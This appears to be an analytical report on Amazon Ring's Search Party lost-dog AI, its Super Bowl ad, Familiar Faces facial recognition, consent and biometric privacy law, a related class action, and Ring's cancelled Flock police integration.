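Jassy's figure of 99 dogs in 90 days is 1.1 a day, or about 400 a year at the same pace. It agrees with the ad's "more than a dog a day" and roughly with the "over 100" that Pogue reported. *Ring founder details the camera company's 'intelligent assistant' era* reports that Siminoff's goal had been to find one dog by the end of the first quarter. No outsider appears to have checked the count, and Ring's product page still gives the daily rate without a total.

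The ad's other number, 10 million missing pets a year, is less reliable. AARP attributes a figure of nearly 10 million to Petco Love Lost, an online service that matches photos of lost and found animals, and *Ring Opens Lost Pet Tracking To Everyone* credits a similar estimate to American Humane. Both estimates are for pets. But Ring's *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026), published six days before the game, gave the number as "more than 10 million dogs", and iSpot.tv also described the missing pets as dogs. The figure for pets has better support, and the one for dogs would mean that about one in nine American dogs goes missing every year.

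Critics divided 400 by 10 million, which gives 0.004%. Briefly's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Prompted a Public Freakout* described their result as a success rate of less than 0.01%. It isn't a success rate, because most of those 10 million animals were never the subject of a Search Party. Many were cats, some were dogs that came home before anyone posted a notice, and until February 2026 people without Ring cameras couldn't start a search.

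Search Party's success rate can't be calculated without a count of searches. If owners started 300 searches in those 90 days, the feature would have helped bring a dog home in about one of every three, compared with about one in a thousand if they started 100,000.

The division does show how little the feature had done to solve the national problem by February. Its contribution also looks small next to the number of lost and found reports in Ring's app, or the number of animals that shelters returned to their owners in 2025, as given in ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report*.

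| Yearly figure | Number | 400 dogs as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pets, as in the ad | 10 million | 0.004% |
| Lost and found pet reports in Ring's app | Over 1 million | Under 0.04% |
| Animals that shelters returned to owners | 638,000 | 0.06% |

Ring had earlier claimed that more than 300,000 pets were reunited with their owners through Neighbors before Search Party, its AI search, existed. Either ordinary notices reunite far more pets than Search Party does, or Ring counted those earlier reunions very generously.

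It is also unclear how much the AI helped find the dogs that Ring counts. Truffle, a Labrador from Bakersfield, California, is on Amazon's list of dogs that Search Party helped. Ring says a neighbour commented on the family's post that they had seen him, then phoned the next morning after spotting him again. Ring mentions no match on a neighbour's camera. Nyx, the husky who dug under a fence, appeared on a neighbour's Ring camera, but Ring doesn't say whether the software identified him or the neighbour recognised him from the notice.

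The case of Lainey, a service dog in training for an Air Force veteran with PTSD, is better documented. AARP reported that a couple of people received alerts and got in touch, but she had gone by the time her owner reached them. The alerts worked as Ring intended and may have told him where to look, but someone else found her several hours later and held on to her until he arrived.

A reunion like that matters to the owner, however small the national percentage. Ackley worried about owners who get a false match. Many Labradors and golden retrievers look alike, and she thought it would be terrible to give people false hope. Ring does not appear to have published how often its matches are wrong.

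Amazon also promised $1 million to equip animal shelters with Ring cameras, an average of less than $250 for each of the more than 4,000 shelters it hopes to help.

### The Brown University shooting and the case for more video

Ring's most serious claim of public benefit concerns Community Requests. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence, Rhode Island, used the feature to ask residents for video. According to Ring, seven neighbours sent 168 videos within hours. One video revealed a new key witness, which Ring says helped police identify the suspect's vehicle and solve the case.

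Ring told this story in the post announcing the end of the Flock deal, where it had good reason to present Community Requests favourably. It didn't say how many owners received the request, or whether detectives would have found the witness by knocking on doors. The account is still plausible, because with a gunman at large, asking a whole area at once is much faster than searching door to door for cameras.

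The case also supports Siminoff's principle better than any of the dog stories do, because police asked for help, seven people chose to give it, and Ring's software did not search anyone's footage for the suspect. It is therefore evidence for voluntary sharing, not for Search Party. Pogue also credits Community Requests with helping to convict the man who murdered four college students in 2022, but the feature did not exist until September 2025. Any request through Ring at the time of the murders would have used the company's earlier police tool.

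In an interview about Nancy Guthrie's disappearance, Siminoff told Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*, that police might have solved the case if her house had had more cameras. He added that Ring's network had produced video of a suspicious car two and a half miles away. TechCrunch remarked that some people would see this as a founder using a kidnapping to sell more of his products.

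Siminoff may be right that another camera would have caught something useful, such as a vehicle. But extra Ring cameras would have helped the FBI only if she had also paid to store their video. He also told Pogue that houses in the area were so spread out that very few cameras faced the street. The video of the car does not appear to have led to a breakthrough.

### What Siminoff conceded

Siminoff partly conceded the criticism of the blue circles. He told Pogue he would have used that moment in the ad to explain that "you get to choose to contact them or not". He told TechCrunch it "wasn't our job to try to poke anyone". He promised the Times that Ring's advertising would use fewer maps, the only change to it that he offered.

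He was less consistent about whether people had good reason to be upset. He told AARP that technology was moving fast enough to cause "a lot of angst and anxiety", which he called "a fair reaction to have". But he told Pogue that the response to Search Party was "definitely an overreaction" by people who didn't necessarily know how it worked. The two statements are compatible if he meant that it is reasonable to fear AI but not this feature.

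He conceded nothing on the product itself. Search Party and Community Requests would both stay, and he told the Times that Ring wanted to add cats to the search. He denied any connection with immigration enforcement and said that nobody at Ring was actively working on a similar search for missing people. He told the Times that what Ring does is "not just like unfettered mass surveillance".

### "Maps are not the problem"

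Critics replied that changing the ad's graphics would leave the same network in place. "Graphics in ads are not the problem," Tuohy wrote in The Verge. She objected that Ring's argument that owners are in control makes customers responsible for how people use the technology, even though Ring had turned Search Party on for all of them. She argued that if the company can do that, it has the control, and nothing guarantees that today's settings will last. She wanted Siminoff to say where he would draw the line.

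Bill Budington of EFF accepted that the visuals mattered, telling ABC News that they were "kind of meant to impress, but they were seen as creepy." But like the other privacy experts, he was concerned about what else a network that can recognise dogs might recognise. TechCrunch asked whether the network would stay as benign as Siminoff intends "regardless of who is in power".

Siminoff's preferred wording would have improved the ad, because viewers who thought Ring was sending their video to strangers would have learned that it wasn't. Other viewers had largely understood the map correctly and objected to software searching a whole neighbourhood's footage at once. People would learn less about that search from future ads with fewer maps.

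Siminoff also told Pogue that "Ring's not doing this collectively across everything". That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's announcement, in which nearby cameras "automatically begin looking" once someone reports a lost dog. Owners can take their cameras out of the search and choose what happens to each matching clip, but Ring decides what the software looks for and how far from the dog's home it looks.

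## Could the dog search be used to find people?

Ring's software currently looks for lost dogs and, during wildfires, for smoke and flames. Critics expect it to look for people next. Ring replies that Search Party doesn't look for people, which may be true of the current feature but doesn't address what the company could or wants to build.

### What Search Party can do now

Ring says on its product page that Search Party "does not use AI to identify pet owners or people". Company spokespeople have worded this limit differently. GeekWire reported that the feature is "not designed to" process human biometrics. TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* quotes a statement that it "does not process human biometrics or track people". According to a Particle News summary, spokesperson Emma Daniels said the feature was not capable of processing human biometrics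 and was separate from Familiar Faces.

Tuohy (2026), in *Ring's AI-powered Search Party won't stop at finding lost dogs*, summarised Ring's position as "not currently capable of searching for people", though "currently" may be her word and not the company's. This is a stronger claim than saying the software was not designed to find people, because software can sometimes do things its makers never designed it for. If it is not capable of finding people, Ring would have to change it first.

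No outside researcher appears to have tested whether the dog search can find people. The matching happens on Ring's servers, so taking a camera apart would reveal little. A tester could start a search with a photo of a person and wait for alerts, but that would check only what the app accepts from the public.

Ring's statement is still believable. Everything the company has published about the feature describes dogs, no one has reported an alert about a person, and a false claim would be a serious risk for a company that has already settled one privacy case with the FTC. But Ring's servers do detect people in the same recordings in order to send owners "person" alerts. Detecting a person is much simpler than identifying one.

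### Matching a dog and recognising a face

Software for finding a particular dog usually works in much the same way as software for finding a particular face. The program finds the dog or face in the picture and crops the image around it. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then turns the crop into a long list of numbers. It has learned to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same individual and different lists for different ones. The program compares the new list with the one from the reference photo and reports a match if they are close enough.

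Ring does not appear to have published the design of its dog matcher. The lost-pet service Petco Love Lost uses an image "similarity" model that seems to be of this type. AARP reports that the model compares a pet's coat pattern, colour, markings and facial features with those of about 250,000 other pets.

The main difference is what the network was trained to recognise. Ring's was trained on "tens of thousands of dog videos", according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *Amazon CEO says the pet-finder AI tool on Ring Doorbells*, and it recognises features such as breed, size, fur pattern and unusual marks. Pogue adds that the software also uses when and where the dog escaped. A network trained this way would produce nearly useless numbers for a human face, so Markey's claim that the technology could "just as easily" identify people is wrong if he meant this program. Ring would need a program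 trained on people, but it already has one in Familiar Faces.

A face is better evidence of identity than a dog's coat, and Amazon promises only to find dogs that "resemble" the missing one. Given a clear picture, good facial recognition software can pick one person out of a very large group, and can usually still do so a year later. But Familiar Faces works at 13 feet at most, while a dog's coat may be visible from across the street, so a face search through doorbells would miss many people who only walked past.

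The closest human equivalent of the dog search would match people by build, hair and clothing, not by face. It would work from further away than face recognition, but only until the person changed clothes. That might be long enough for police looking for someone who fled 20 minutes ago. Stanley's imagined search for political T-shirts would also rely on clothing.

### What a search for people would need

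Ring already has most of the parts, but they belong to different features with different rules.

| What the search would need | What Ring has | What Ring would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A way to start a search on other people's cameras | Search Party, for dogs | Accept a photo or description of a person |
| Software that can tell people apart | Familiar Faces, and a tool that searches video by description | Let someone other than the camera's owner use it |
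| Enough cameras | Search Party, on by default outdoors | Turn on face scanning, which is off by default, or search by clothing instead |
| Recordings that servers can read | Cloud processing of subscribers' video | Work within the new default encryption, under which Ring deletes its keys after 24 hours |

Most critics have worried about Ring combining Search Party with Familiar Faces, but the description tool may be an easier way to find people. Tuohy points out that owners can already use AI to search their own footage for "virtually anything, including people, pets, and vehicles". If Ring let a neighbour or a police officer run that search across a whole area, they could look for someone without scanning faces. A search for a suspect's car, for example, could be used to look for the driver without any human biometrics.

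Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Siminoff told GeekWire in 2025 that Ring could not have built Search Party at a reasonable cost even two years earlier. Ring has now paid to make one search work across many owners' cameras, so the next one would presumably be cheaper. Pogue quotes the business magazine Inc. as saying that expanding "what—or who" the system can find is "not a major technical leap".

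Accuracy would be a bigger problem with people than with dogs. Suppose a face matcher wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, and 500 cameras each record 20 strangers a day. For each person it was looking for, the search would make 10,000 comparisons a day and produce about one false alert. A false match in a search for a suspect could send the police to an innocent person's door, which is more serious than a dog owner's wasted trip and disappointment.

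Ring has given one answer about finding a person across its whole network, and it is hard to interpret. In 2025, EFF asked Ring in writing whether it would be technically able, if police compelled it, to identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Ring replied to both questions with only the word "No."

The "No" may answer both questions or only the second. Even on the reading that favours Ring, it describes the system in November 2025, a month before Familiar Faces was due to reach customers. In the same document, Ring listed "database isolation" among its protections for face data, which probably means it stores some of the data separately, perhaps by customer. This separation would make a search across the network harder, but Ring could remove it.

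Ring could therefore probably build a search for people without inventing much new technology. It would have to accept false matches and deal with the laws that already keep Familiar Faces out of some places.

### "First for finding dogs"

The best-known evidence of Ring's aims is an email that 404 Media published on 18 February 2026, ten days after the ad. Siminoff had sent it to all Ring employees in early October 2025, soon after announcing Search Party, which he called the most innovative thing Ring had ever launched. He wrote that Search Party's "foundation", created "first for finding dogs", would become one of the most important pieces of technology for achieving Ring's mission. He said employees could now see a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". There were "so many things to do to get there", he wrote, but Ring finally had the chance to "fully complete what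 we started".

The email is authentic. Ring confirmed to The Verge that Siminoff wrote it.

9to5Mac wrote that the email proved the move from dogs to humans was "a firm plan". The Maricopa County Libertarian Party, in a post on X, treated it as proof that the Flock partnership had been a mass surveillance system from the start, although the published passages don't mention Flock. Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* (2026) called the phrase about crime "particularly troubling" but cautioned that an email doesn't necessarily show a company plan.

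Engadget's reading is better. The word "first" shows only that Siminoff expected other uses, and Ring had openly promised some of them. According to Tom's Guide's *Ring will help you find a lost dog*, the company said when it announced Search Party that it would later add cats and other animals. The phrase about crime is more revealing. Tuohy and TechRadar both pointed out that dogs don't commit crimes, and Tuohy said the same of wildfires. A search limited to dogs could therefore do little to reduce crime. Siminoff evidently believed that something built on Search Party would help deal with people who commit crimes.

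He did not say what that would be, and the published passages don't mention facial recognition, a product or a date. He may have been thinking of a search for suspects or stolen cars, or just of more neighbours responding to alerts. Engadget reports that in an earlier email he suggested Community Requests could have helped catch the killer of Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist shot dead in September 2025. That shows an interest in finding suspects, but Community Requests relies on people looking through their own recordings.

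Siminoff had also made the claim about crime in public. *Ring's Jamie Siminoff thinks AI can reduce crime*, a Decoder podcast episode from before the leak, introduced him as someone who had told The Verge that Ring could "almost zero out crime" in the average neighbourhood. On the podcast, according to Tuohy, he described AI that would give owners more context and alert them to anomalies, instead of sending dozens of notifications about unimportant events. Each owner's cameras could do this without a search across the neighbourhood. The leak newly revealed that he had told his staff Search Party was the foundation for almost eliminating crime.

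Ring replied that the email was meant "to speak broadly to the long-term potential" of features that customers control. A spokesperson told TechRadar that "no single feature is designed to 'zero out crime'" and that tools like Search Party are "purpose-built for specific use cases". The spokesperson also said that Siminoff writes such emails knowing they may leak.

That last remark is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the leak exposed a secret plot, but it also makes the email harder to dismiss as careless. The rest of the reply describes what Ring's tools do now, and Engadget noticed that it gave no information about what they would do in future. TechRadar took the reply to mean that Ring had not designed features like Search Party to be extended to other subjects, but Ring didn't say that much in the statements TechRadar quotes. A company can build one tool for dogs and later another for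 people, and both would be "purpose-built".

### Fires, cats and missing people

Amazon had already announced a second use for Search Party, called Fire Watch, by the time the email leaked. The announcement came in January 2026, a year after the Los Angeles fires, and the rollout was scheduled to begin that spring. When Watch Duty reports a wildfire, subscribers' outdoor cameras in the alert zone automatically start checking video for smoke or flames. Ring's help page presents Fire Watch as part of Search Party, alongside the dog search.

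Fire Watch confirms that Ring saw Search Party as a general method, in which an event nearby prompts many households' cameras to look for something. It is weak evidence that Ring is moving towards searching for people, because the software only has to recognise smoke, not tell one fire from another. The earlier dog search is closer to a search for a person in that respect, because it looks for one individual.

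Fire Watch loosens the rule that owners approve each clip, since one decision can cover a day of images. An owner who agrees to help during a fire shares a continuing series of still images, along with the camera's location, for up to 24 hours, and can stop early or extend the period. Watch Duty, the non-profit that reports the fires, may put the images on a public map, and Ring warns that they might remain public after the owner stops sharing. Ring also warns that the AI can miss real fires and report false ones. Most people would probably accept these terms in an emergency.

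Siminoff's comments to Pogue address a search for people more directly than the leaked email does. He said he had toyed with a similar feature for missing children and people with dementia who wander off, which would give camera owners the same choice. He mentioned Silver Alerts, public notices about missing older people, and said the idea made sense in places like Minnesota, where the cold can make getting lost dangerous. Pogue says there are about 2,500 Silver Alerts a year.

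"But we are not at all actively working on it," Siminoff added. He said Ring would first have to think about "unintended consequences".

If the search covered people, an abusive man could report a partner who had fled as missing and use neighbours' cameras to look for her. Ring could reduce that danger by accepting searches only from the police or another agency that had checked the report, but police could then start an AI search of private cameras, which is what many critics fear. The software would also work much the same way whether the photo showed a lost grandfather or a suspect, so only Ring's rules would separate the two uses.

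In an earlier scheme with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Ring showed missing-child posters to users within three to five miles of where a child was last seen, Good Morning America reported. Users decided for themselves, without AI, whether they had seen the child. An AI search would probably find more children, because few people check their recordings, but it would also examine everyone else who passed the cameras.

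As of December 2026, Ring does not appear to have announced a search for people or added the promised search for cats. The latest expansion of the dog search was to the United Kingdom. Wilmot (2026), in *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates*, reported in September that it would launch there in October. The absence of a search for people ten months after the ad is some evidence that Ring had no firm plan close to launch, though the hostile reaction also gave it good reason to wait.

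### What evidence would settle the dispute

An independent audit could establish whether Search Party currently identifies people. The auditors would need access to Ring's servers to test the dog matcher with pictures of people and check which other programs run when a search starts. Ring could clear up much of the doubt about its wider abilities by answering EFF's two questions separately and saying whether an employee could run one search across many customers' face data.

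Ring's intent is harder to establish from outside the company. The most useful evidence would be the internal documents that Krishnamoorthi requested about using Ring's cameras to identify individuals. If they showed that Ring had assigned staff or money to a search for suspects, the critics would have been right about the email. Siminoff's assurances would be much more convincing if the documents showed that Ring had considered the idea and rejected it.

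Even then, the documents would cover only Ring's plans so far. If Ring publicly promised not to search customers' cameras for a person, whether by face, clothing or car, people could hold the company to it, since the FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as deception. In February, Tuohy asked in The Verge, "Will Search Party stop at tracking humans?" Ring does not appear to have made such a promise.

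## Did the people being scanned agree to it?

Siminoff's claim that owners are in control is strongest for sharing clips. It is weaker for the scan that comes first, and it does not apply to passersby who have no Ring account.

### What an owner's silence means

Suppose a camera owner pays for video storage but never opens the Ring app and didn't read Siminoff's email about Search Party. A family two streets away reports a lost spaniel. Ring's servers check the owner's recordings, find a similar dog and send an alert, which the owner doesn't see. A few hours later the search expires, and the family never learns that the clip exists.

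If a camera owner does nothing, Ring scans the recordings but doesn't share the clip. Ring can fairly say that the owner's video stayed private, and its product page promises that "nothing is shared automatically". Congressman Krishnamoorthi objects that the owner never agreed to the search. In a passage quoted by his office, he wrote that Search Party scans a neighbourhood's recordings "with only passive consent from the camera owner".

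A default like this is easier to defend if the scan is harmless and most owners would agree to it. Both may be true of a search for a lost dog, but Ring does not appear to have published any evidence of what owners would choose.

Ring already asks for consent elsewhere in its app. On its help page for facial recognition, *Familiar Faces (beta)*, Ring tells owners to read and accept a consent prompt for AI features, if one appears, before they turn the feature on. A similar prompt for Search Party would have reached everyone who uses the app, and owners who never open it would have stayed out of the search.

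The email was a poor substitute. T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs* reported that customers speculated Ring would turn the feature on for them, because the email said they could always turn it off.

Krishnamoorthi also called the opt-out "confusing for users" because it took six steps. Only five of them concern the dog search, and turning on Familiar Faces takes about as many taps, so the length is a minor problem. The bigger problem is that owners have to know there is something to turn off. Consumer Reports found Search Party on by default when it reviewed Ring's settings after the game, and Ring does not appear to have changed that since.

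Owners can also mute Search Party's notifications. This presumably doesn't stop the scanning, so an owner who mutes them could wrongly think their camera is no longer part of the search.

### People who own no camera

Search Party adds little to what Ring already does with footage of passers-by, since its cameras already record them and its software already checks clips for people. If Ring is right that the dog search doesn't process human biometrics, the search creates no new record of anyone's identity. But a clip of a lost dog may also show a person, such as a neighbour or someone leading the dog away. When the camera owner shares that clip, other people in the area can see who was there, and the person shown has no say in whether it is shared.

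Familiar Faces creates a new record by saving a photo of each face it detects to the owner's library. The owner can filter recordings to find every time a particular person came to the property. This might help a parent check when a child got home, but it would also let someone keep track of a partner's visitors.

Markey asked Amazon in October 2025 how Ring would get informed consent from everyone whose face it scans, including passers-by, delivery workers and guests. Brian Huseman, Amazon's vice president of public policy, replied on 21 November that customers agree to follow the law when they use Ring products, and that the app reminds them they may need other people's consent (Amazon, 2025). Markey had also asked how Amazon tells people approaching a house that a camera may collect their biometric data. Huseman referred him to the same answer, which describes no notice to anyone except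 the customer.

That leaves camera owners to get consent, which they often can't do. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) points out that a homeowner can ask a sister or a regular babysitter, but not a courier who has yet to arrive or a stranger cutting across the drive. Even if a courier would agree, the camera can scan their face before anyone opens the door to ask.

### How long Ring keeps a face, and how to have it deleted

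Ring has given different accounts of how long it keeps faces. Earlier in November 2025, Ring told EFF that it would remove an unnamed face if the person did not reappear within the owner's video storage period of 30 to 180 days. Huseman then told Markey that Ring removes unnamed faces after 30 days and keeps named ones until the owner deletes them. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, Ring's support pages had added a limit for named faces by June 2026, and Ring now deletes any profile after 180 days without a match.

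Huseman's letter left out that the 30 days restart each time the camera recognises the face. A tourist who walks past once will be gone from the library in a month, but a postal worker who comes every weekday could stay on file for years, even if no one enters their name.

Huseman wrote that people who appear in someone else's Ring recordings should contact the camera's owner directly, because owners are best placed to find the right videos. That advice is reasonable for a dinner guest but much less useful to delivery drivers, who would have to make separate requests at "hundreds or thousands of homes", according to Markey's office, as quoted by SmarterArticles. Amazon says its own drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. Drivers have no practical way to tell which of those homes have Familiar Faces turned on.

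Even if an owner deletes a driver's profile on request, the camera will presumably create a new one at the next delivery unless the owner also turns the feature off. Amazon runs both the deliveries and Ring, so it could at least warn its own drivers that customers' doorbells may scan their faces.

### Amazon's case for Familiar Faces

Amazon gave Markey two main reasons for offering Familiar Faces. The feature lets owners silence alerts about people they know, so that they notice unusual visitors. Huseman also wrote that customers expect facial recognition because it is "a common feature in smart security cameras".

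He was right that facial recognition is common in home cameras. Google's Nest cameras have it, and so does Blink, Amazon's other camera brand, under rules much like Ring's. In October 2026, Apple announced cameras that recognise familiar faces. But the people who expect the feature are mostly those who buy cameras, so the number of companies offering it is not evidence that passers-by have agreed to be scanned.

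Amazon's better argument is that Familiar Faces is off by default, so an owner has to choose to turn it on. EFF asked Ring to promise to keep it that way. Ring replied only that customers "have control over whether they want to turn on familiar faces", and EFF took this as a refusal. Ring may never change the setting, but EFF had good reason to ask because Ring had turned on Search Party for everyone.

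Amazon gave Markey little information that outsiders could check. It said Ring tests its facial recognition for bias across demographic groups but does not publish detailed results. When Markey asked about privacy assessments or third-party audits, Huseman described only reviews by Ring's own staff.

### What biometric privacy laws require

The strictest American rules on face scans come from states and cities. Illinois requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue if it doesn't. Texas also requires notice and consent, but only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Portland, Oregon, bars private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops.

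These laws have been expensive for technology companies. EFF notes that Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over scanning faces in users' photos, including the faces of people without accounts. Its parent company, Meta, later paid $1.4 billion in a similar Texas case. Google paid Texas $1.375 billion to settle a suit alleging, among other things, that its Nest cameras captured the face of "any Texan who happens to come into view".

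Not all of Ring's competitors have withheld face recognition in the same places as Ring, according to help pages from Google (*Troubleshoot familiar face detection*), Wyze and the home-security company Alarm.com. Alarm.com's *Familiar Face Analytics* recognises up to five people.

| Company | Face recognition unavailable | Face recognition limited |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Illinois, Texas, Portland, Quebec | None listed |
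| Google Nest | Illinois | None listed |
| Alarm.com | Illinois, Texas, Portland (offered only in the US) | None listed |
| Wyze | Illinois | California, Colorado, Connecticut, New York City, Oregon, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Washington state, Quebec |

EFF argues that the feature's absence from Illinois and Texas strongly suggests it could not survive legal scrutiny there. That may be true, but Ring could also be avoiding those states because lawsuits are costly even when a company wins. Either way, Ring won't scan a courier's face in Chicago but may do so across the state line in Indiana.

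Other states have rules that could apply to Ring. EFF counted at least 16 with broad privacy laws that often require opt-in consent for sensitive data, which typically includes biometric data. EFF reads Maryland's law as essentially prohibiting the companies it covers from collecting bystanders' biometric data. Washington, Amazon's home state, had never enforced its 2017 biometric privacy law as of November 2025, according to EFF. A stronger Washington law from 2023 lets individuals sue.

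Amazon's duty to get consent depends largely on whether the law treats Ring or the camera owner as the one collecting the face data. In Colorado, for example, a company needs consent if it decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data. Ring can point out that the feature does nothing until an owner turns it on, and that the profiles are in that owner's account. But Ring wrote the software, runs it on its own servers and sets the retention periods. EFF's view that Amazon has its own duty to get consent therefore seems stronger than Amazon's view that a reminder to owners is enough.

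Regulators would have to test that in most states, because the broad privacy laws generally don't let individuals sue. No state regulator appears to have brought a case against Ring over Familiar Faces.

### The class action against Amazon and Ring

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, filed *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) on 1 June in the federal court for the Western District of Washington. He says he visited friends and relatives whose Ring cameras had Familiar Faces turned on, and that the feature collected his face data without notice or payment. He proposed a nationwide class of everyone whose face data the feature had collected, and a subclass for Virginians.

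Sigwalt asked for at least $5 million. That is roughly the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, so it is a poor guide to what the case might be worth. His lawyers also want a court order to stop the alleged violations.

Sigwalt originally sued under Virginia's consumer protection law, its Computer Crimes Act and a statute against using someone's name or picture commercially without permission. He also claimed negligence, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense) and intrusion upon seclusion, a form of invasion of privacy. None of these claims relied on a biometric privacy law. Virginia's general privacy law covers biometric data, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

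The plaintiffs had amended the complaint by 8 June, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*, before Judge Kymberly Evanson.

Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the biometric privacy lawsuit over Familiar Faces. They argue that the complaint doesn't show that Ring processed the plaintiffs' faces, and that the plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

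A passer-by can't easily prove that a particular camera scanned them, because the evidence is in the owner's account and on Amazon's servers. Eight Virginians suing Google over Nest cameras make a similar complaint, saying Google designed its system so that people could hardly ever find out which cameras had scanned them. Sigwalt's account puts him in a better position than a passing stranger, since he could ask his friends and relatives to look for his face in their libraries.

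Amazon's second argument may be harder to overcome. Judges are often reluctant to let people use general laws to get around a legislature's decision to leave enforcement to the attorney general. The intrusion claim doesn't depend on a statute, but it usually requires an invasion of something private. A visitor's face on a front porch is often visible from the street. The plaintiffs' best reply is that being seen on a porch is different from having a company measure and store your face. If Amazon wins on this point, the court will have ruled that these laws give the plaintiffs no claim, without deciding whether anyone consented.

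The court does not appear to have ruled on the request to dismiss, and it had not certified a class by early November. In September a judge in California combined three similar cases against Google. Google's response was due on 1 December.

### Which objections apply to which feature

The complaint about the default setting applies to Search Party, not Familiar Faces. It is mainly on behalf of camera owners, and Ring could resolve it by asking them once for permission. But people without cameras would still appear in footage from owners who said yes.

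If Ring's description of the dog search is accurate, the objection to collecting biometric data without consent applies only to Familiar Faces. Critics therefore have little basis in biometric privacy law for challenging Search Party, and the dog search could continue unchanged even if the plaintiffs in Washington win completely. Ring's help page compares Familiar Faces to the way people "recognize friends and family". That comparison fits people the owner knows, but not strangers, whose faces most homeowners would soon forget. Most homeowners also don't keep a searchable record of each visit.

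Ring could reduce the problem by discarding every face that doesn't match someone the owner has named with that person's permission. Owners would still get alerts about family and friends, and Ring would keep no profiles of strangers. But Ring would still have to scan strangers' faces to rule them out, and in Illinois even a brief scan could lead to a lawsuit.

The broadest objection is that people never agreed to appear in the recordings. It applies to any doorbell camera that films beyond its owner's property, even one that keeps all its video at home, so it would remain if Ring dropped both features. Owners can do more about this than about face scanning, for example by pointing the camera away from the pavement or putting up a sign.

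## What Ring changed: the Flock cancellation and new video encryption

Ring and its critics also disagree about who besides the owner can access a recording. Someone might be happy for Ring's software to search their footage for a lost dog but still not want the police, immigration agents or a Ring employee to watch it. Ring made two changes in 2026 that affect who has access. It cancelled its link with Flock in February, and in August it announced TAKE, an encryption system that limits how long the company can open its customers' video.

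### How Ring video might have reached ICE

The Flock link would have let police send Community Requests from Flock's software. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, reports that the companies wanted to make it easier for police to request and receive footage.

Immigration agents had no role in the plan, since Community Requests come from local agencies, but critics feared that clips could reach them indirectly. A police department that received a clip would have decided what to do with it, and some departments cooperate with ICE. Flock says its customers own the data its cameras capture. *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the company as writing that if a department chooses to work with ICE, "Flock has no ability to override that decision". Flock was describing its own cameras,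 but it would probably have had no more control over a doorbell clip.

Critics also had reason to doubt Flock's assurances. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) quotes a letter to Flock from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Flock had told his office that it gave four federal agencies access to its systems in a pilot earlier that year. Customs and Border Protection ran about 200 searches, and Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, ran about 175. Flock also admitted that it had wrongly told customers it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and blamed "internal miscommunication".

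Flock told Wyden that the pilot was over. In March 2026 a spokesperson told Gioino that federal agencies have no contracts with Flock and so "cannot directly access data on the platform". That does not rule out indirect access, in which a local officer runs a search for a federal agent. Flock says it automatically blocks immigration-related searches across California. Wyden argued that such filters are meaningless, because they check the reason an officer types in, and an officer can type "investigation".

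In the pilot, federal agencies searched licence-plate data, which officers can look through without asking the people recorded. A Ring clip would have entered the system only after its owner sent it, so the fear that ICE would browse doorbell cameras at will was mistaken. It was more reasonable to fear that a clip volunteered for a burglary case might later help with an immigration arrest, although Fight for the Future cites no such case on its "Ring = ICE" campaign page.

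Siminoff has denied that Ring has any relationship with ICE, and the campaign page contains no evidence of one. But ICE, like any agency, can send Ring a legal demand without such a relationship. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* say that, except in emergencies, the company hands over video only in response to a search warrant, not a subpoena. They also say Ring would object to a subpoena for the locations of every Ring device in a city.

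### The route through Axon

Ring kept its other partner, Axon, which still handles Community Requests and stores the clips. In a 2025 newsletter, before the ad aired, EFF wrote that it was easy to imagine police using their renewed access to Ring recordings for "abortion investigations or immigration enforcement".

Fight for the Future objects to Axon's ties with the border agency and links to an Axon blog post about accountability at America's borders. Selling products to a federal agency doesn't give that agency access to a local department's evidence, so these ties are weaker evidence than the campaign implies. The worry about local police and Flock applies equally to Axon and is a better objection, because once a clip is in a department's evidence account, the department controls it and the owner can't take it back.

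Dropping Flock therefore prevented a second route but left the first open. An owner who worried in January that a clip might reach ICE through the local police had just as much reason to worry in March. The cancellation did keep Ring's requests out of software made by a company that had misinformed its customers about federal access.

### Why Ring dropped Flock

Ring announced on 12 February that it had made a "joint decision" with Flock to cancel the integration after "a comprehensive review" found that it would take much more time and resources than expected. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026), published the same day, gives no engineering reason and states only that the decision let both companies "best serve their respective customers and communities". Flock's spokesperson later told Gioino that the work would be difficult with current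 resources, an explanation closer to Ring's.

Neither company mentioned the ad in its announcement. "We didn't know the Super Bowl ad was coming," the Flock spokesperson told Gioino, adding that Flock had nothing to do with it. Journalists have often connected the ad to the cancellation. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reported that Ring "stepped away from the partnership following backlash" to the ad. The cancellation did follow the backlash, but many readers will take this wording to mean that the backlash caused it.

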